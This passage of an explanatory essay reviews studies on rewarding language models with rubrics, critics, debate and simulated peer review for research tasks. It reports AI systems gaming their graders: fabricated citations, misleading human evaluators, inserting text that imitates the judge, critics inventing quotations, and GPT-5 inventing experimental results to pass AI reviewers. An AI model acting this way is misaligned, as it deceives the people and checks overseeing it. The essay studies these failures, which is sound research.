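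"Rubrics as Rewards" trained a seven-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, on about 20,000 science prompts. Larger models used a reference answer to write a rubric of 7 to 20 items for each prompt. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the trained model scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on overall scores out of ten. But GPT-4o-mini graded both the training answers and this test, so part of the gain could come from learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. The model also gained 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. This smaller gain is more convincing because the questions have known answers. Using the same rubric for every prompt worked less well than tailoring one to each.

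### Research plans and a hidden rubric

Goel and colleagues applied this approach to research plans. They needed thousands of research goals with a rubric for each, so they worked backwards from published papers:

1. Llama-4-Maverick, a model from Meta, reads a paper and picks out up to three insights.
2. For each insight, it describes the problem as the researchers faced it beforehand, and this description becomes the research goal. It also writes 15 requirements for a good plan and a summary of the paper's solution.
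3. Claude-4-Sonnet cuts the 15 requirements to ten and selects the best goal from each paper.

One of the goals is to design a way to automatically improve the documentation that language models read when they use software tools. Half of its rubric repeats requirements stated in the goal, such as working without human help and handling many tools. The other half covers things the goal doesn't state, such as trying out the tools in varied ways.

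Some of the unstated requirements look like parts of the paper's own solution. One is to use trial and error, as people do when learning to use tools, and another is to decide when to stop by comparing consecutive versions of the documentation. A plan that solved the problem differently could lose marks on both. A rubric from a published paper may therefore train a generator to rediscover what its field already does. However, the experts who later reviewed the rubrics considered 84% of the items necessary for a good plan.

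During training, the frozen copy of the original model that graded the plans saw the summary of the paper's solution as well as the rubric hidden from the generator. It had to list the plan's weaknesses first, because models of this size were otherwise too lenient. For each requirement, it then checked the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines:

- It covers everything in the requirement.
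- It is specific enough to carry out.
- It has no serious flaw that the plan overlooks.
- It gives good reasons for its choices.
- It avoids unnecessary cost and effort.
- It raises no ethical problems.
- It is consistent with the rest of the plan.

A requirement counted as met only if the grader found no violation of any guideline. The reward was

$$\text{reward} = \frac{\text{requirements met}}{\text{requirements in the rubric}} - \text{format penalty}$$

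The format penalty is 1 if the plan is longer than 750 words or lacks the tags that mark where it begins and ends, and 0 otherwise. A plan that meets six of ten requirements earns 0.6 at 750 words and −0.4 at 751. Goel and colleagues added the limit because plans became much longer in early experiments. A longer plan has more chances to satisfy each requirement, and model graders are biased towards length anyway. There was no limit on how long the generator could reason before writing the plan.

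### What the experts thought

In the main experiment, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters was trained on machine-learning goals. Afterwards, 25 experts compared the trained model's plans with the original model's for 100 new goals. Three experts judged each pair, with 45 minutes for each comparison.

| Which plan is better? | Share of judgements in favour of the trained model |
|---|---|
| Overall usefulness | 70.0% |
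| Addressing the goal's requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely research outcomes | 73.4% |
| Soundness | 72.5% |
| Clarity about what to do | 43.7% |
| Feasibility | 36.4% |

The average mark rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. Experts found the trained model's plans more thorough but harder to carry out, with more unnecessary steps.

The study gives good evidence that training on rubrics produced plans that experts prefer. But nobody carried out the plans, so the 73.4% for likely outcomes is a forecast. In Si, Hashimoto and Yang's study of executed ideas, reviewers' scores before the experiments only weakly predicted their scores afterwards, which is a reason to be cautious about such forecasts. Plans with unnecessary steps might do particularly badly when someone implements them.

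A jury of three models, GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude-4-Sonnet, compared the same pairs of plans. Its majority verdict matched the experts' in 69.2% of cases. That sounds high, but both groups usually preferred the trained model, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The jury reached 0.297, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 56% agreement. Goel and colleagues conclude that such grading is noisy for individual plans but useful on average. GRPO, however, uses the score of each individual plan, and many training steps average out only the random errors.

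On the trained model's plans, the jury agreed with the experts about only 45% of individual requirements, and nearly all of the disagreement came from the jury being stricter. It accepted 34.9% of the requirements that the experts considered met and 3.2% of those they considered unmet. In the terms used earlier, $\phi/\psi$ is about 11, which would be very good for a filter. The experts often accepted a requirement that the plan addressed imperfectly, so some of the jury's rejections may have been right.

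These figures describe three large models, and the grader used in training was much smaller. The figures also apply only to machine learning. Goel and colleagues trained separate models on medical papers and on recent preprints from eight quantitative fields, but had no experts judge the results. The jury's rubric scores improved in both cases, but the jury members disagreed when they chose between whole plans. GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini-2.5-Pro preferred the trained models' plans, whereas Claude-4-Sonnet chose them in fewer than 30% of comparisons.

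### Where the training grader went wrong

Goel and colleagues used Claude-4-Sonnet as a held-out grader during training. Its scores and the training grader's rose together until about step 120. After that, only the training grader's scores kept rising, which is the pattern of over-optimisation described in the section on imperfect filters. Plans from late in training contained more superfluous detail, which may have led the smaller training grader to wrongly rate them as more specific. The researchers therefore used the model from step 100 for the human study.

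Stopping there did not avoid every problem. Claude-4-Sonnet rated the plans as less efficient in cost and effort as training went on, while the training grader rated them as more efficient. The experts' low marks for feasibility suggest that Claude-4-Sonnet's ratings were correct. The overall score hid the decline in efficiency because other qualities improved at the same time.

The held-out grader, Claude-4-Sonnet, was unreliable. When it compared whole plans, it agreed with the experts only 50% of the time (kappa 0.08), while GPT-5-Thinking agreed with them 75.3% of the time (kappa 0.44). Claude-4-Sonnet may have been better at spotting particular faults than at weighing them against each other. Goel and colleagues also used its scores to choose which version of their method to adopt. The next table shows its scores for versions of a smaller, four-billion-parameter model.

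| Training | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0% |
| Imitating the summaries of the papers' solutions | 3.4% |
| Full method | 29.7% |
| Full method without the paper's rubric | 20.9% |
| Full method without the seven guidelines | 19.8% |
| Full method with a penalty for drifting from the original model | 23.3% |
| Full method without selecting the best goal from each paper | 28.8% |

The rubric and the guidelines each contributed a lot, while the careful selection of goals hardly mattered. The imitation result is surprising because the summaries themselves met 24.1% of the requirements. A model trained to reproduce them picked up their style, even their opening word, but began to ignore requirements stated in the goal. A model trained on good examples may therefore not learn what makes them good.

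### Where the requirements come from

The information that a rubric takes from a finished paper seems to matter more than who writes the rubric. In another experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained models on 3,500 HealthBench prompts. Models trained with physicians' rubrics scored 34.8%, and those trained with rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers scored 35.9%. When the rubrics were written by a model without reference answers, the score was only 32.0%, about the same as when the grader compared each output with a reference answer and marked it out of ten.

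An open research question has no reference answer, so a developer might ask experts what they look for in a good research plan. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes doing this for the much simpler task of rewording search queries. Experts graded about 100 reworded queries and explained their grades. The researchers condensed the explanations into four criteria. Before any training, they checked the scores these criteria produced against expert grades they had set aside. The same procedure for 100 research plans would take 50 hours of expert time if each plan took half an hour. It would also give the developer an early estimate of how often the grader is wrong.

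Bansal and colleagues also preferred a graded score because it can separate near misses from much worse attempts when every attempt fails. If a model succeeds 10% of the time and makes eight attempts, all eight will fail in 43% of cases, and a pass-or-fail reward then provides no training signal for GRPO. In their experiments, rewards varied within 44% of groups of attempts under the graded reward, compared with 6.5% under a pass-or-fail one. Part of the reward came from automatic measures of search quality, so the benefit of the experts' criteria alone is unclear.

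A third source of rubrics needs neither papers nor experts. In *Compute as Teacher* (Jayalath, Goel and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote eight answers to each question. A frozen copy of the model combined them into a single improved answer and turned that answer into at least five yes-or-no criteria. GPT-4o checked each of the eight answers against the criteria, and the reward was the fraction met.

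Combining drafts of a research plan could work well when the drafts have different strengths. If one draft includes repeated runs and another tests whether smaller steps alone would give the saving, the combined plan can do both, and each draft then loses marks for whatever it omits. Combining can occasionally produce something that none of the drafts contains. On about 1% of the mathematics problems in one test set, the combined answer was correct although all eight attempts were wrong.

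On HealthBench, rubrics from combined answers did about as well as physicians' rubrics for two of the three models tested, and they beat direct grading for all three. The largest relative improvement over the untrained model was 30%. The method depended on GPT-4o, a stronger model than those being trained, to apply the criteria. It also stops helping once the eight answers become alike, because combining them then adds nothing. If every draft gives garbled text as the cause without testing any alternative, the combined plan will probably do the same, and its rubric will reward the shared mistake much as a majority vote would.

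### Changing the rubric during training

The longer a rubric stays the same, the more time a generator has to learn to score well without improving. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) trained a model with eight billion parameters and updated their rubrics as it changed. They trained it for "deep research", which means searching for sources and writing a long answer with citations. This is closer to reviewing literature than to running experiments, but grading it poses a similar problem, because the grader may lack the facts that a good answer should contain.

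To give it those facts, a program first searches the web for each question, and a model writes an initial rubric from the results. At each training step, the model that writes the rubrics compares the generator's latest answers and the sources it found, then adds criteria for undesirable habits and for strengths the rubric does not yet cover. For example, if the generator copies passages word for word from its sources so that its citations match perfectly, a new criterion can penalise this. The system then drops any added criterion on which all the answers score the same, and keeps those on which scores vary most.

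Dropping criteria on which every draft scores the same saves money without changing GRPO's advantages at that step. But if every draft lacks the decisive control experiment, the criterion that requires it disappears from the list. A later draft that includes the control may then receive no reward for it, unless the model that writes the rubrics proposes the criterion again.

Shao and colleagues compared several fixed rubrics over 500 training steps. The average score on four sets of questions started at 54.7 and rose to 56.7 with rubrics based on web searches, 55.6 with rubrics written without searching, and 54.8 with one general instruction for all questions. In longer runs, updating the search-based rubrics raised scores by as much as two points, and this advantage grew as training went on. Search-based rubrics, whether fixed or updated, also beat random rewards, so the gains were not just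 a side effect of training. The full training run raised the average from 53.9 to 65.6.

Most of the benefit did not depend on a stronger grader. Training for 1,000 steps raised the score by 4.4 points when the original eight-billion-parameter model wrote and applied the rubrics itself, and by 5.7 points when GPT-4.1 and a smaller version of it did. Shao and colleagues also report that runs with a higher training reward did not always do better on the test questions, a finding that applies to every method in this section.

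Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, instead added prepared criteria one at a time. They first trained models to write short stories scored on a single criterion, such as a coherent plot. The score on that criterion kept rising, but overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then declined. So they introduced a new criterion every 100 steps. The newest received half of the weight, and the earlier ones shared the other half equally.

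They also replaced marks with comparisons. A frozen copy of the original model compared every pair of stories on each criterion, and a story's reward was its win rate:

$$R_i = \sum_{m=1}^{k} w_m\,\frac{\text{wins of story } i \text{ on criterion } m}{G-1}$$

where $k$ is the number of criteria so far and $G$ is the number of stories. With five criteria, the newest has a weight of 0.5 and the others 0.125 each. Comparisons have the advantage that a story cannot reach a maximum score and stay there, because the stories it has to beat keep improving. On the other hand, a win rate gives no indication of absolute quality. If eight research plans all lack a baseline, one of them still comes first. The method also needs many comparisons. Eight outputs form 28 pairs, so a rubric of 13 criteria requires 364 comparisons per prompt.

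A model with four billion parameters kept improving for more than 1,000 training steps. On one set of writing prompts, its stories beat the original model's 73.9% of the time, compared with 57.5% after training on a fixed rubric with absolute scores. Three professional annotators preferred its stories 70.5% of the time. At the end of training, it kept 93% of its original entropy, a measure of variety, compared with 73% for the fixed rubric.

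The win rates depend heavily on the setup. Three random orders of the criteria gave win rates between 73.9% and 81.0% on those prompts, but between 51.4% and 72.1% on another set. A penalty for drifting from the original model reduced the 73.9% to 50.5%, which is almost no improvement. Goel and colleagues also got better results without this penalty, so this standard protection against over-optimisation may also prevent much of the learning.

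On HealthBench, the method improved scores by 14.6%, slightly more than the 13.5% from rubrics tailored to each question. Nearly all of the method's gain remained when Motwani and colleagues used absolute scores instead of comparisons. They explain that health criteria, such as whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects, are easier to check than the quality of a plot. Research has both kinds of requirements, since a grader can easily see whether a plan includes repeated runs, but judging whether its rationale is convincing is more like judging a plot. Motwani and colleagues have not tested the method on research plans, but they propose to do so by training on the early stages of a project first, then adding later stages along with their criteria.

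### What graders reward by mistake

Length is the easiest of these biases to control, because a program can count words. But a generator can still fill the space within a word limit with the wrong things. Goel and colleagues' later plans stayed within 750 words but contained superfluous detail, which must have taken space from something else.

Graders may also favour writing that resembles their own. This would be hard to notice in self-training, where the grader is often a copy of the generator. Goel and colleagues compared existing models using a jury of three graders that included GPT-5-Thinking, which also wrote the highest-scoring plans. GPT-5-Thinking still came first when they counted only the other two graders' scores, so simple self-preference is an unlikely explanation. However, large models from different companies may share preferences that human experts do not. The check also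 doesn't show whether the training grader preferred its own style.

Citations are a more serious problem, because readers reasonably take them as evidence. A paper on garbled training text looks better supported if it cites ten earlier studies, and a grader that does not look them up cannot detect whether any are invented. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) investigated whether training encourages models to exploit this with fake citations. Naboulsi pre-registered the study, putting its hypotheses and methods of analysis on public record before any model answered a question.

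Twelve models answered 900 questions about law, science and medicine. The models came from three families, each consisting of a base model not yet trained to follow instructions and three later versions. Some questions were about well-known publications, some about obscure ones, and some about things that do not exist. Each model answered every question under several sets of instructions, one of which requested at least two citations. The table shows the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation, or with a real one that did not support the claim.

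| | No further instructions | Citations requested |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| Later versions | 34.2% | 73.7% |

Longer answers have room for more citations, so Naboulsi also requested long answers without mentioning sources. In the later versions, the request for citations produced 28.4 percentage points more fabrication than the request for length. The difference was 12.6 points with the registered method of checking citations, before it was corrected, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

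The low rates for base models do not show that they were careful, because they seldom cited anything. In one family, only 5.3% of the base model's answers contained a citation, compared with 76% for the final version. Naboulsi added three more models, including a base model that fabricated more citations when asked for sources, but the increase in the later versions still held.

Naboulsi predicted that if training rewarded fabrication, fabrication would increase most for obscure publications, where a real citation exists but the model is unlikely to remember it. Fabrication rose steeply at later stages of training, but it did not rise significantly more for obscure publications. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that later versions have learned to follow instructions and so supply citations on request whether or not they know any.

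Naboulsi then trained a simple grader using only surface features of citations, with no information about whether the citations were real. It rated the later versions' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. This shows that a grader that doesn't check whether citations are real would reward fabrication, but not that such a reward caused it. Testing that would require changing the reward during training and measuring whether fabrication changed. Naboulsi therefore answers the title's question with "possibly, but not proven". The study is also limited because only one person labelled the sample used to validate the automatic checks, and the main results cover only openly available models with 8 to 72 billion parameters.

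Looking up each reference would remove much of the incentive, but the lookup is itself imperfect. Searches of publication databases agreed with hand-checked labels on only 46% of a sample, partly because a missing record can mean either that a work does not exist or that the database does not cover it. Naboulsi needed a second model with web access to resolve the doubtful cases. Whether a real source supports the claim is harder still, because the grader has to read it. (Training a grader to predict how often others will cite a paper is a different method, which the section on citations covers.)

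### Human approval can mislead too

Replacing the model with human graders would not necessarily solve these problems. Naboulsi describes a study by Wen and colleagues (2024), who found that models trained on human feedback learned to mislead their evaluators without being trained to. They called this U-Sophistry (the U stands for "unintended"). A detector they had trained on models deliberately trained to mislead failed to recognise U-Sophistry.

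The earlier example of 1,000 papers shows how this could look like progress. The filter accepted 420 papers, of which 180 were correct. Suppose that experts are the filter, and that training makes the 800 wrong papers more persuasive without making any more papers correct, so the experts approve 60% of the wrong papers instead of 30%. They now approve 660 papers, of which still only 180 are correct. The approval rate has risen from 42% to 66%, but the share of approved papers that are correct has fallen from 43% to 27%.

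The experts in Goel and colleagues' study had 45 minutes for each comparison and judged output from a generator that had never trained on their approval, which put them in a better position than most graders. If their preferences became the training reward, the 70% figure would no longer be an independent test. A finished paper could also mislead experts more easily than a plan could, because it contains results they cannot verify by reading. They would need the logs, the code or a repeated run, and probably help finding the weak points, which the critics in the next section are meant to provide.

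More recent work suggests that models can learn to focus on the grader itself. Naboulsi reports that Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 80 tasks chosen because their scoring was easy to exploit. In 27% of episodes, they found signs in the model's reasoning that it was trying to please the grader. The model also misbehaved on tasks far from those in training, yet many standard safety evaluations showed no difference between it and the original model. Because Qi and colleagues selected the tasks for their weaknesses, the 27% figure is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training.

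## Does surviving criticism show that work is sound?

A rubric tests a paper against requirements that somebody wrote in advance. A critic, meaning a model whose task is to find flaws, can also raise problems that nobody anticipated. The filter keeps the papers in which the critics find no serious flaws. Surviving it is evidence that a paper is sound only to the extent that the critics would have caught a flaw if there had been one, so approval from a critic that almost never objects is almost no evidence.

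### What each extra critic adds

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 papers are sound, and that a critic catches half of the flawed papers and wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones. It passes 180 sound papers and 400 flawed ones, so 31% of the papers that pass are sound. If papers must pass three such critics whose mistakes are independent, 146 sound papers and 100 flawed ones get through, and the sound share rises to 59%. Each critic multiplies the odds that a surviving paper is sound by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8.

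Suppose that half of the flawed papers have a flaw that no critic can see, and that every critic always catches the rest. One critic still catches half of the flawed papers, so precision stays at 0.31. With three critics, precision falls to 0.27, because the extra critics reject more sound papers but no more flawed ones.

| Critics a paper must pass | Sound papers kept | Precision if mistakes are independent | Precision if critics share a blind spot |
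|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 73% | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 59% | 0.83 | 0.23 |

In the last column, precision could not exceed one third even if the critics never rejected sound work, because 400 flawed papers would always survive alongside the 200 sound ones. A developer who tests one critic at a time can't tell which column applies. The developer has to record which flaws each critic misses and whether the others miss them too.

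### How much critics miss in real papers

Real critics seem to fall between these two cases. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together they found 93, including 22 of the 29 that the best system missed.

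In all seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information from the paper instead of inserting a mistake. The systems share a blind spot like the one in the example, which is worrying for training because leaving something out takes no skill. The garbled-text paper's author might test the method on clean text, find the same 15% saving, and not report it. A critic could complain that the test was missing, but could not learn from the paper that the test's result contradicted the main claim.

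Litvak did not measure false positives, so some of the systems may have found many errors by flagging almost everything. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, inserted 357 errors into 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They compared twelve reviewers on these papers, and also ran them on clean copies to measure false positives. One of the twelve, their own system, looked up cited papers, checked equations with computer algebra and ran code to test numerical claims. Looking up the sources gave it an advantage in finding citation errors in astrophysics, but in machine learning it found them no better than the best single model, apparently because the models had already learned that literature in training. This suggests that outside information helps most on subjects the critic has learned least about, which would include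 most new research.

Some kinds of error are much harder to find than others. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two older models on 145 verified errors. The better model, Pixtral-Large, found about two thirds of the invalid statistical claims, but neither model ever detected that a paper had reversed the direction of a trend. Telling Pixtral-Large to verify the content raised its overall detection rate from below 20% to only 25%.

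Planted errors may also differ from the errors researchers make. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) used 26 mathematics and computer science papers with 29 known errors in equations or proofs, all made by the original authors. Gemini 3.1 Pro found more than half of the errors without any special procedure. This rate is close to the catch rate in the worked example, though the sample is small and covers errors that a careful reader can find in the text.

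### A critic with a referee

A critic's objection can itself be wrong, so it helps to have something that can settle the matter. *RLAC* (2025) describes a training method built on this idea, reinforcement learning with an adversarial critic:

1. The generator writes several outputs for a prompt, such as ten short biographies of the same person.
2. The critic reads an output and names a point on which it is likely to fail, such as a date of birth.
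3. An external validator checks that point. For biographies, it compares the claim with Wikipedia. For code, the critic proposes a test case, and the validator determines whether the program handles it correctly.
4. If the output fails, the critic earns a reward of 1 and the generator 0. If it passes, the generator earns 1 and the critic 0.
5. Both models learn from pairs of their own successes and failures through Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes the better output of a pair more likely relative to the worse one.

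A biography is fully correct only if every claim in it is correct, so checking the weakest claim is enough, provided that the critic can find it. In symbols, the two models play the game

$$\max_{\text{generator}}\;\min_{\text{critic}}\;\mathbb{E}\,[R(a,c)]$$

where $R(a,c)$ is 1 if output $a$ passes test $c$ and 0 if it fails.

This reduces the amount of checking needed. When an eight-billion-parameter model wrote eight-sentence biographies, the share of correct facts rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% with 5.7 times as many checks. In programming, *RLAC* reports an average score of 56.6 across several tests, compared with 55.1 before training and 55.9 for a method that ran about 40 times as many test cases. The programming gain is small, and the biography results cover only 50 test subjects. The same validator supplied the training signal and the final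 score for the biographies, although its link to Wikipedia makes it harder to exploit than a grader's opinion.

The validator matters as much as the critic. When random verdicts replaced the validator's, a four-billion-parameter model had 60.7% correct facts after training, slightly worse than the 61.9% it had before.

A critic could at least reduce the computation needed to validate research. By the earlier estimate, a full test of whether garbled text explains the 15% saving would take 480 processor-days. If the critic proposed the most damaging alternative, that smaller steps alone would do as well, five new runs would test it in 40 processor-days. Experiments cannot settle other objections, such as that the question was not worth asking.

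### When another model has to decide

A developer without a validator can ask a model to judge the criticism. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) did this for creative writing and for reports based on scientific literature. The critic wrote four critiques of each draft, and the generator revised the draft in response to each critique. A judge model then read the draft, critique and revision, and scored the critique from 1 to 10 based on whether it identified a real weakness, whether the generator followed it and whether the aspect it targeted improved.

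The critic learned from these scores through GRPO. The generator then learned through DPO to write more like the revisions that a judge preferred to the original drafts. Over three rounds, the critic adapted to the generator's current weaknesses, and the generator to the critic's advice.

| Critic used in training the generator | Score on a set of writing tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 72.3 |
| Untrained model with 120 billion parameters | 75.4 |
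| Trained critic with eight billion parameters | 76.0 |
| The same critic, retrained as the generator improved | 76.7 |

The improvement depended on the content of the critique. Before the generator was trained, revising with the trained critic's guidance raised the writing score by 2.8 points. Revising without a critique raised it by 1.0, and revising with a critique of a different text raised it by 0.6. Three students also compared the generator trained with the critic to the original on 50 writing prompts. By majority vote, they preferred the trained generator on 42 prompts and the original on three.

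These results show that criticism can improve writing, but not that work which survives criticism is true. The judge decides whether a weakness is real, so a critic can earn a high score for a false objection that the judge believes. Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 rescore a sample, and it picked the same best candidate for 89.5% of prompts. This agreement makes it unlikely that the results come from a quirk of one judge, but both judges could make the same mistake. On the literature reports, the share of reference points that the text contradicted barely changed, from 1.15% to 1.03%.

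A research critic trained this way might learn to demand changes that make the text look better. If it asked for a test of smaller steps, a generator that could not run experiments would have to narrow its claim or invent the result, and a judge that saw only the text might reward either response.

### Checking the criticisms themselves

Surviving criticism is better evidence of soundness for mathematical proofs, because everything needed to judge a proof is in the text. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) trained a model to grade proofs written in ordinary mathematical language. Experts marked a set of proofs as sound (1), sound apart from minor errors or omissions (0.5), or fundamentally flawed (0). The model received more reward the closer its mark was to the experts' mark.

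This left a loophole. A grader could correctly reject a flawed proof while complaining about an error that wasn't there. So the researchers trained another model, a meta-verifier, to check whether the alleged errors existed and justified the mark. The grader's reward became

$$R = R_{\text{format}}\cdot R_{\text{score}}\cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

where $R_{\text{format}}$ requires the correct layout, $R_{\text{score}}$ measures agreement with the experts' mark, and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the quality of the criticism. Because the terms multiply, a correct mark supported by an invented flaw earns nothing. The average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in the marks, though the meta-verifier measured this improvement as well as rewarding it.

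The generator had to write a proof and then criticise it. The proof determined 76% of its reward, and the other 24% depended on whether its self-assessment was accurate and well-founded. If the proof was badly flawed, the generator could still earn 0.24 by reporting that, but it would earn nothing if it rated the proof perfect.

As the proofs improved, experts took longer and longer to find the remaining errors, so Shao, Luo and colleagues automated the marking. The grader analysed each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every analysis that reported a problem. If the meta-verifier upheld enough of the analyses that gave the lowest mark, the proof received that mark. If no analysis identified a valid problem, the proof counted as correct. Unclear cases were sent to experts or left out of the training set. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human marking entirely.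 The researchers say its marks agreed well with experts' marks, but give no figure.

This method labels work as correct if it survives criticism. As with repeated self-checks, that is reasonable only for flaws that the grader sometimes notices. If each analysis independently has a 10% chance of catching a particular error, 64 analyses will all miss it only about 0.1% of the time.

The final results suggest that few errors in competition proofs escaped all of the grader's checks. The system generated and revised many proofs per problem and checked each up to 64 times, and experts marked the best ones. It solved five of six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. The proofs that solved a problem completely had passed all 64 checks, and for unsolved problems the generator usually identified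 the real faults in its own attempts. But competition problems are meant to have solutions of manageable length, and their proofs don't depend on unreported experiments.

### Rising marks over repeated revisions

Data science is closer to ordinary research, since the critic has to judge code, data and conclusions together. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026), seven models each chose a question, downloaded data, analysed them and wrote a short paper. A program ran the code, and a grader marked the project against 26 criteria. The writer revised its work twice, each time after receiving marks and comments. Every model graded itself and every other model, with three runs for each pair of writer and grader.

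The average mark rose from 59% to 76%. Much of the gain came from having more time to work. In marks given by models other than the writer, final projects revised with feedback averaged 73%, those revised without it 65%, and those written in one long session with the same total budget 63%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 94% with feedback, 93% without it and 95% in a single session, so feedback did not measurably improve its work.

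Feedback helped most when the writer had broken a rule without realising it. Claude Haiku 4.5 often generated its data instead of downloading them. Its final projects averaged 45% when graders pointed this out and 8% when it revised without feedback. Feedback from weaker graders did little to improve the work of stronger writers. Two of the graders gave perfect marks to 41% and 51% of the projects they graded, so their feedback gave those writers nothing to correct.

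Small improvements in the mark often did not show that the work had improved. When a grader marked the same project three times, its scores differed by almost four percentage points on average, and about half of the changes between rounds were within the grader's own variation. Models also marked their own final projects about nine points higher on average than other graders did. Haiku 4.5 marked its own work 37 points higher, while Opus 5.5 marked its own seven points lower.

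Alexander also took one high-scoring project, planted seven faults in it one at a time, and had every model grade each version. Only one of the faults, the use of simulated data, substantially lowered the marks. The test covered a single project, but it suggests that a paper can keep a serious error through several rounds of criticism, even if its mark rises each time.

### Debate

The critics discussed so far mostly comment once, with no further exchange. In debate, the writer can reply, and a judge decides who is right. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise models more knowledgeable than themselves. Two equally capable models defend opposing answers, and a person or weaker model picks the winner.

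The main argument for debate is that it leaves the judge little to check. If a paper's conclusion depends on 100 steps, the opponent can point to the weakest one and the judge can examine only that. Telling the truth should then be the best way to win, because a capable opponent will expose a false claim. This could fail if a debater builds an argument so tangled that its opponent can't isolate the error, or if the judge prefers a confident falsehood to a careful correction.

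Irving and colleagues originally found that debaters could help a judge with limited information classify images by revealing useful parts of them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) recounts mixed results since then. Short debates about a long text initially failed to help judges, but debate did help when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not see. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not reliably beat asking the judge directly. Some of the benefit therefore came from the debaters' access to evidence rather than from the arguing itself.

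*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) investigated when debate helps a judge that sees all the information. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Debate worked better than letting the solver argue unopposed in three of five pairings of models, mainly because the judge accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often, and made no difference in the other two.

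The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling correct work from incorrect work and the judge checked its objections instead of summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but a developer could test both conditions before using a critic as a filter. A single independent critique provided most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

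People may make better use of debates than weaker models do. Carro and colleagues tested 507 participants and several model judges on little-known scientific and technological developments. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate about them, and chose again. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but did not improve when a single model argued for one answer. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a change that could be due to chance. Adding more model judges did not significantly help.

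The human participants did improve, but judgments this accurate would still filter papers poorly. Guessing between two statements gives 50% accuracy, and the participants began below that because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to hold a false belief about the topic. If 20% of papers were sound, and reviewers accepted 57.6% of the sound papers and 42.4% of the flawed ones, only 25% of the accepted papers would be sound. Expert reviewers with hours to check the evidence should do much better.

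### Training through debate

A judge that is reliable on ordinary outputs may fail once a generator has been trained against it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a critic can prevent this failure. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdict serves as the reward. They trained one model to play both generator and critic on mathematics problems, with a smaller, frozen model as the judge. The judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six votes went to the generator, it earned a reward of 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25. The researchers knew the true answers but used them only to measure progress.

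Without a critic, the generator learned to insert comments that imitated the judge or the critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. The peak was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the true answers supplied the reward. Staying near the peak matters more than the extra two points, because a developer who can't measure correctness doesn't know when to stop training.

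In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but left less room to explain a subtle error. The researchers told the critic to confirm correct solutions but rewarded it only for defeating the generator, so by the end of training it rarely conceded and often quibbled about the wording of the problem. It also invented quotations when the judge was weaker.

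A rebuttal from the generator partly made up for the weaker judge. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals made no difference, but their models did not train on the debates. Both studies used tasks with definite answers, which a research judge would not have. Kenton and colleagues warn that without such answers, persuasive arguments may be much harder to distinguish from sound ones.

### Simulated peer review

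Peer review is the established way of criticising a finished paper, so developers have tried to automate it. *CycleResearcher* (2024) describes a training loop in which one model writes papers and another, CycleReviewer, scores them as a conference might. The writing model is trained to prefer its higher-scoring papers, then writes new ones for the next round. *CycleResearcher* reports that the papers approached the quality of human preprints "in simulated reviews". This result is encouraging only if a simulated review can detect unsound work, because the writing model was trained to score well in that kind of review.

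Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *BadScientist* by having GPT-5 write machine-learning papers without running any experiments. GPT-5 invented the results and used one or more methods to make them look convincing. Three models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, reviewed each paper. The researchers set the passing score so that the panel would accept about 32% of real submissions, which was a major conference's acceptance rate in 2025.

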